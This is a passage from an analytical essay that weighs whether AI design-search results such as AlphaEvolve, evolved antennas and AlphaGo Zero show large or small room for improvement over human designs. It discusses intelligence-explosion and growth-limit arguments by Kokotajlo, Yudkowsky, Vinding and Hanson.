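Unequal computing budgets have a similar effect. Suppose an older search improves its result by 1% each time its computing budget doubles, and a new method beats it by 4% using 64 times as much computing. Matching that budget would take six doublings and improve the older search's result by about 6%, leaving the new method about 2% behind. Budgets and baselines were a large part of the AlphaChip dispute. Comparisons with AlphaEvolve are also difficult because Google hasn't published how much computing AlphaEvolve's records took.

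The largest gain, even when accurately reported, can mislead readers about the gain to expect in other cases. On the factorial problem, AlphaEvolve's largest gain was from 51 to 54, so someone could truthfully write in a press release that it improved results "by up to 5.9%". The average gain was 2.0% over the 20 values of N where it improved the result, and zero over the others, so a reader who expected 5.9% for the next value of N would usually be wrong.

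### Reasons the count may be too low

Companies also have reasons to keep good results private. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year before Novikov and colleagues announced it, so a count of public successes in early 2025 would have missed one of the most valuable. A chipmaker with a better multiplier has even less reason to tell its competitors. This secrecy doesn't necessarily make the published success rate too low, because companies also keep their failures private, and those are less likely ever to come out.

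A stronger reason is that the 2025 results came from models that are now old. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro as the models behind AlphaEvolve's results. Better models help. In tests by Georgiev and colleagues, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on the lowest-peak problem, and on a harder problem it never found the most elaborate constructions.

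Newer systems have since solved problems of other kinds. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Pro models with resolving many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI's internal Astra model with ten results on longstanding questions. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has also improved bounds for Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in any large enough network, and for the travelling salesman problem. These reports list only successes, so they can't be used to calculate a newer rate to replace the 34%. Rerunning the 44 problems that AlphaEvolve failed to improve in 2025 would help, because any that a newer model improves must have had room for improvement in 2025.

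## What do these gains imply about a designer more capable than people?

People cite results like these when they debate AI systems that might one day design better than any person. Some take the evolved antenna as a sign that human engineering is far from the best possible. Others point out that electric motors already turn about 90% of the energy they receive into work, and expect little more from a cleverer designer. We can use these results to partly test the premises of both arguments.

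### The argument that a lot of room is left

The argument for large headroom has four steps:

1. Simple search programs have beaten designs by experts.
2. If a simple search can beat a design, that design was far from the best possible.
3. A much more capable designer would find whatever the search can find, and a lot more.
4. Such a designer would therefore greatly improve many technologies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, used the antenna from NASA's ST5 mission this way in 2021. He asked what people could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times as much computing. One of his five answers was an engineering program that spends a million times as much computing on its simulations, tries 1,000 variations of each design and continues for 1,000 generations, which uses up the trillion. He cited the evolved antennas as a precedent, calling them "massively more efficient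 and high-performing" than the contractor's. On whether the program would be a big deal, he wrote, "I'm not sure it would be."

One reviewer objected that Kokotajlo had described a huge effort without saying what it would achieve. A reader who works in aerospace added that many problems there need experimental data more than they need computing. For instance, nobody can simulate how propellant sloshes in zero gravity without good measurements. Kokotajlo agreed that this could make the program fail, but replied that engineers already find their simulations useful and should find better ones more useful.

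In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an AI that uses its abilities to improve itself. He asks how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and compares this return to the number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if that number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

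He gives arguments for both a low return and a high one. In most search problems, equal steps of progress take exponentially more computing. Suppose that improvement is the natural logarithm of the work invested. Then 1,000 units of work bring 6.908 units of improvement, and adding those to the original 1,000 raises the improvement only to 6.915. As evidence for a high return, he cites human evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before.

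Among the design results, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training comes closest to such a loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models. For the loop to continue at the same rate, that saving would have to lead to another at least as large, and Google has not reported one.

Yudkowsky found stronger support in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and within three days it was better than any person. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky stressed that the program played better because it used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. He took this to confirm his earlier verdict that "our accumulated skills are crap". In a later comment on the post, Kokotajlo made a similar point about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had beaten many specialized programs with a simple design and a lot of computing.

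After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a Go rating of almost 5,200, about 1,500 points above the best human player, Ke Jie, who was rated about 3,700 (World Economic Forum, 2017). On this scale, a lead of d points means 10^(d/400) wins for every loss, so a 1,500-point lead means about 5,600 wins for every loss. The best chess programs led Magnus Carlsen by about 600 points, or about 32 wins for every loss.

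But most of that lead did not come from discarding human knowledge. AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, used the same kind of network and search but began by training on human games and kept some hand-made features. Its rating was 4,858, only about 330 points below AlphaGo Zero's. Human knowledge held it back somewhat, but it still ended up far ahead of every person. Go also has fixed rules and an exact score, so a program can play millions of practice games without building anything.

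### The argument that little room is left

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. Large efforts to improve mature designs have gained a few percent.
2. Where a large effort gains little, little room is left.
3. No designer, however capable, can gain more than the room that exists.
4. Extra intelligence is therefore worth little in such fields.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding reaches the same conclusion from physical limits instead of disappointing searches. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), he notes that electric pumps and motors are about 90% efficient and the best solar panels over 40%, and writes that many technologies "can at most be marginally improved". A 90% efficient motor can be improved to deliver at most 11% more work from the same electricity.

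Vinding repeated the motor example in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, and a commenter called it "seriously cherry picked". The commenter pointed out that when it is 10°C colder outside than inside, physics allows a heat pump to deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but real ones deliver about four. Rock crushers are about 1% efficient, and a typical field turns about 0.1% of its sunlight into food. Vinding answered that he had not offered motors and pumps as typical of all technologies. He added that engineers long ago reached another limit by sending messages at the speed of light.

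Those figures overstate how much the heat pump could improve. The limit of 30 assumes that heat flows into and out of the pump with no temperature difference, which would take infinitely long. Suppose the fluid inside must be 10°C colder than the outdoor air to absorb heat and 10°C warmer than the room to release it. The pump then has to raise the heat by 30°C instead of 10°C, and the limit falls to about 10. A real pump could improve by a factor of at most 2.5, rather than 7.5, unless its owner paid for larger heat exchangers.

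Conversely, the motor may have more room for improvement than we would guess from its efficiency. Raising its efficiency from 90% to 95% adds less than 6% to its output but halves the heat it gives off, so it needs less cooling. Vinding's figure doesn't cover the motor's weight, price and lifetime, which may be much further from their limits.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated Yudkowsky for years, makes a related argument but doesn't claim that little room for improvement is left. In *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier exchange on Overcoming Bias about Go programs, Hanson writes that "big lumps are rare" in innovation and that most of the value comes from many small improvements. A reader supported him with the example of a program for the board game Arimaa that had gained about 400 rating points in a year, with no single change contributing more than about 80.

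Matrix multiplication is an exception, because four results account for nearly nine-tenths of the fall in its exponent since 1969. But Hanson's claim is about economic value, and only Strassen's result has sped up a practical program. Hanson asked Yudkowsky's side for a dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI program improve in larger jumps. The design results can't provide one, since most companies publish only their successes.

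### What a gain says about the next one

The first argument is right that searches have beaten experts, but a large gain doesn't always mean the experts' design was poor for its purpose. GE's bracket lost 84% of its weight partly because a 3D printer could make shapes a milling machine couldn't. LLVM's short sorting routines became much faster mainly through a technique that other programmers had already published. In both cases, a good engineer given the same freedom or enough time could have made most of the improvement.

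Even a real gain shows only how much the old design could be improved, not how much its successor can be. If the evolved antennas were as much better as Kokotajlo believed, a more capable designer has less left to improve. A pair of them was already 93% efficient.

These gains also don't imply that intelligence would add more than simple search has. A search may succeed because the problem only requires trying many candidates. Computers have found the shortest program of a certain kind for sorting three numbers by checking every possible one, so no designer can improve on it. In the tests by Gideoni and colleagues, very simple sampling often did as well as an evolutionary search, and reformulating one problem helped far more than changing the search method. Intelligence seems to have helped most in deciding what to search, and people made that decision.

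The same fact weakens the argument that small gains mean little room for improvement remains. People choose the representation, the objective and the requirements, so the gain from a search is only a lower bound on the possible improvement. In matrix multiplication, the remaining room for reducing the exponent was about 30 times the reduction achieved between 1990 and 2025, though anyone judging by that tiny reduction would have expected almost none. Researchers had tried hard, but nearly all of them had worked on the same method.

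Repeated failure to improve a design is better evidence of a common limit when teams use different encodings, objectives and starting designs and all stop near the same value. Attention kernels nearly meet this condition, because several expert groups and Nvidia's agent reached similar speeds on the same chip. But the hardware's maximum is about a third higher, and all the kernels perform the same calculation.

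### How the jet engine replaced the propeller

If a machine can work without a certain part, little room for improvement in that part doesn't limit how much the machine can improve. The history of fast aircraft shows how misleading it can be to judge a machine's potential by measuring how much one part can still improve.

By the late 1930s, a good propeller turned roughly 80% of an engine's power into useful work at high speed, so a perfect one would have delivered 25% more. But the power needed to overcome air resistance rises with roughly the cube of speed, so this would have made an aircraft only about 8% faster. A propeller's tips also move faster than the aircraft, so as better engines make the aircraft faster, the tips approach the speed of sound and shock waves waste more and more of the power.

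In April 1939 a special-purpose Messerschmitt with a piston engine and a propeller set a speed record of 755 km/h. A perfect propeller might have raised that to about 815 km/h. In November 1945 a Gloster Meteor, a British fighter with two jet engines instead of a propeller, reached 975 km/h, an increase of 29% in six and a half years. Piston-engined aircraft took until 1989 to reach 850 km/h, 13% above the 1939 record. An engineer in 1939 who predicted future aircraft speeds from how much propellers could still improve would have greatly underestimated them, even with a correct estimate for the propeller.

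The jet engine was not better on every measure. Early jets such as the Meteor burned far more fuel, and propellers are still the better choice for many slower aircraft. Jets also depended on new alloys that could survive the heat inside a turbine, so part of the gain came from removing a constraint.

The new design also took a long time to develop. Frank Whittle, a young officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, filed a patent for a jet engine in January 1930, but the first British jet did not fly until May 1941. The Air Ministry showed little interest at first, and Whittle let the patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee. A more capable designer might have had the idea earlier or made fewer mistakes in the drawings, but would still have needed money, alloys, test engines and a customer.

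### What a proven limit rules out

A lower bound is much stronger evidence than a failed search, but it covers only the designs that its assumptions describe. OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 rules out a lower exponent, but not an algorithm with smaller constant factors. It also doesn't show that a given program has to multiply such large matrices.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, which limits how efficient ordinary computers can become. The commenter who objected to Vinding's examples estimates that ordinary computers could become about 100,000 times more efficient before they reach such a limit. A "reversible" computer, which never erases its intermediate results, could in principle go much further because Landauer's argument applies only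 to erasing, but nobody has built a practical one.

Everyday engineering has similar ways around physical limits. Even the best possible heat pump needs some electricity, but a well-insulated house hardly needs the pump. A message can't travel faster than light, but a company can keep a copy of its data in a city near its users so that messages have less distance to travel.

A limit on efficiency doesn't limit total output either. Yudkowsky has claimed that the human brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave a lot of room for better computers. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* rejects that estimate. But a reply points out that developers could make up for inefficient hardware by using more material and energy. A computer in a warehouse can use more power than a brain. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their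 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but deny that AI must "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range".

That denial is reasonable, because there is no physical reason for the limits to lie just above human ability. In a mature field, though, people may already have come close to a limit. A routine for sorting four items, for example, was already as short as the rules of DeepMind's game allowed before any machine tried to shorten it.

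### Better designs, faster design and new kinds of design

A more capable designer might improve a product under the same requirements, reach an equally good design sooner, or invent a kind of product nobody had considered. The remaining room for improvement in the existing design limits only the first of these.

The gains in AMD's processor blocks, Nvidia's adders and the steel of a bridge girder came mostly from better versions of existing designs, and they tended to be modest where experts had worked longest. But modest gains can multiply when they occur in different layers of a system. Suppose a better algorithm needs 10% fewer calculations, the program runs each calculation in 10% less computer time, the chip uses 10% less energy in that time, and the data centre uses 10% less energy for each unit the chip uses. Total energy use falls by 34%, because each layer passes less work to the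 next. By contrast, weight savings in separate parts of an aircraft only add up, each in proportion to that part's share of the total weight.

Several projects saved more time than power or material. NASA's team produced new antennas within a month of a change in orbit. OpenAI's models matched about a year of progress on AMD's chips in less than five months, which is at least 2.4 times as fast. If design took less work, products could also get better, because it would become worthwhile to improve parts that nobody has bothered with. The bracket and LLVM's sorting routines had a lot of room for improvement because experts had more valuable work to do.

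How much a better designer speeds up the whole process depends on the other steps. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the effect of AI on research with three quantities: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the work. Suppose a chip takes nine months to design and another nine to manufacture and test. A designer that finished instantly would cut the project from 18 months to nine, and a more capable designer would not shorten it further.

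*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Fitting a hundred years of progress into five would require a 20-fold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, tasks that did not speed up could make up at most 5% of the original time, so nearly all testing, construction and approval would have to speed up too.

Vinding doubts that this would happen. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding imagines a million times as many agents writing software and expects shortages of hardware and energy to soon hold them back. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who wrote *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (2025) with Ioana Marinescu, takes a similar view in *Intelligence saturation*, writing, "Intelligence is powerful. But it saturates." A reader replied that the argument depends on robots. If robots are clumsy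 mainly because their software is poor, better AI would also speed up physical work, and the bottleneck would shrink.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organizations to limit the pace of change. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that it changes society only as people build applications and adopt them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that the pace will depend on "human and organizational change more than progress in capabilities". Slow adoption wouldn't show that designs are close to their limits, because poor designs could also be slow to be replaced, as Whittle found. The delay would also vary between industries. Google could put a new scheduling formula into its data centres without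 asking anyone else, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy regulators before it can fly a lighter wing.

Machines have invented fewer new kinds of design. The clearest example is OpenAI's use of polynomials to multiply matrices, which replaced the method that had produced every record since the late 1980s. The pixelated metal on radio chips is also new, and even an expert can't explain why some of it works, but the metal does the same job as before in the same sort of amplifier. In most of the hardware projects, people settled the architecture before the search began, so the search could improve that kind of design but not invent another. NASA's engineers chose four arms for their first antenna, and Nvidia's program could produce only one family of adders.
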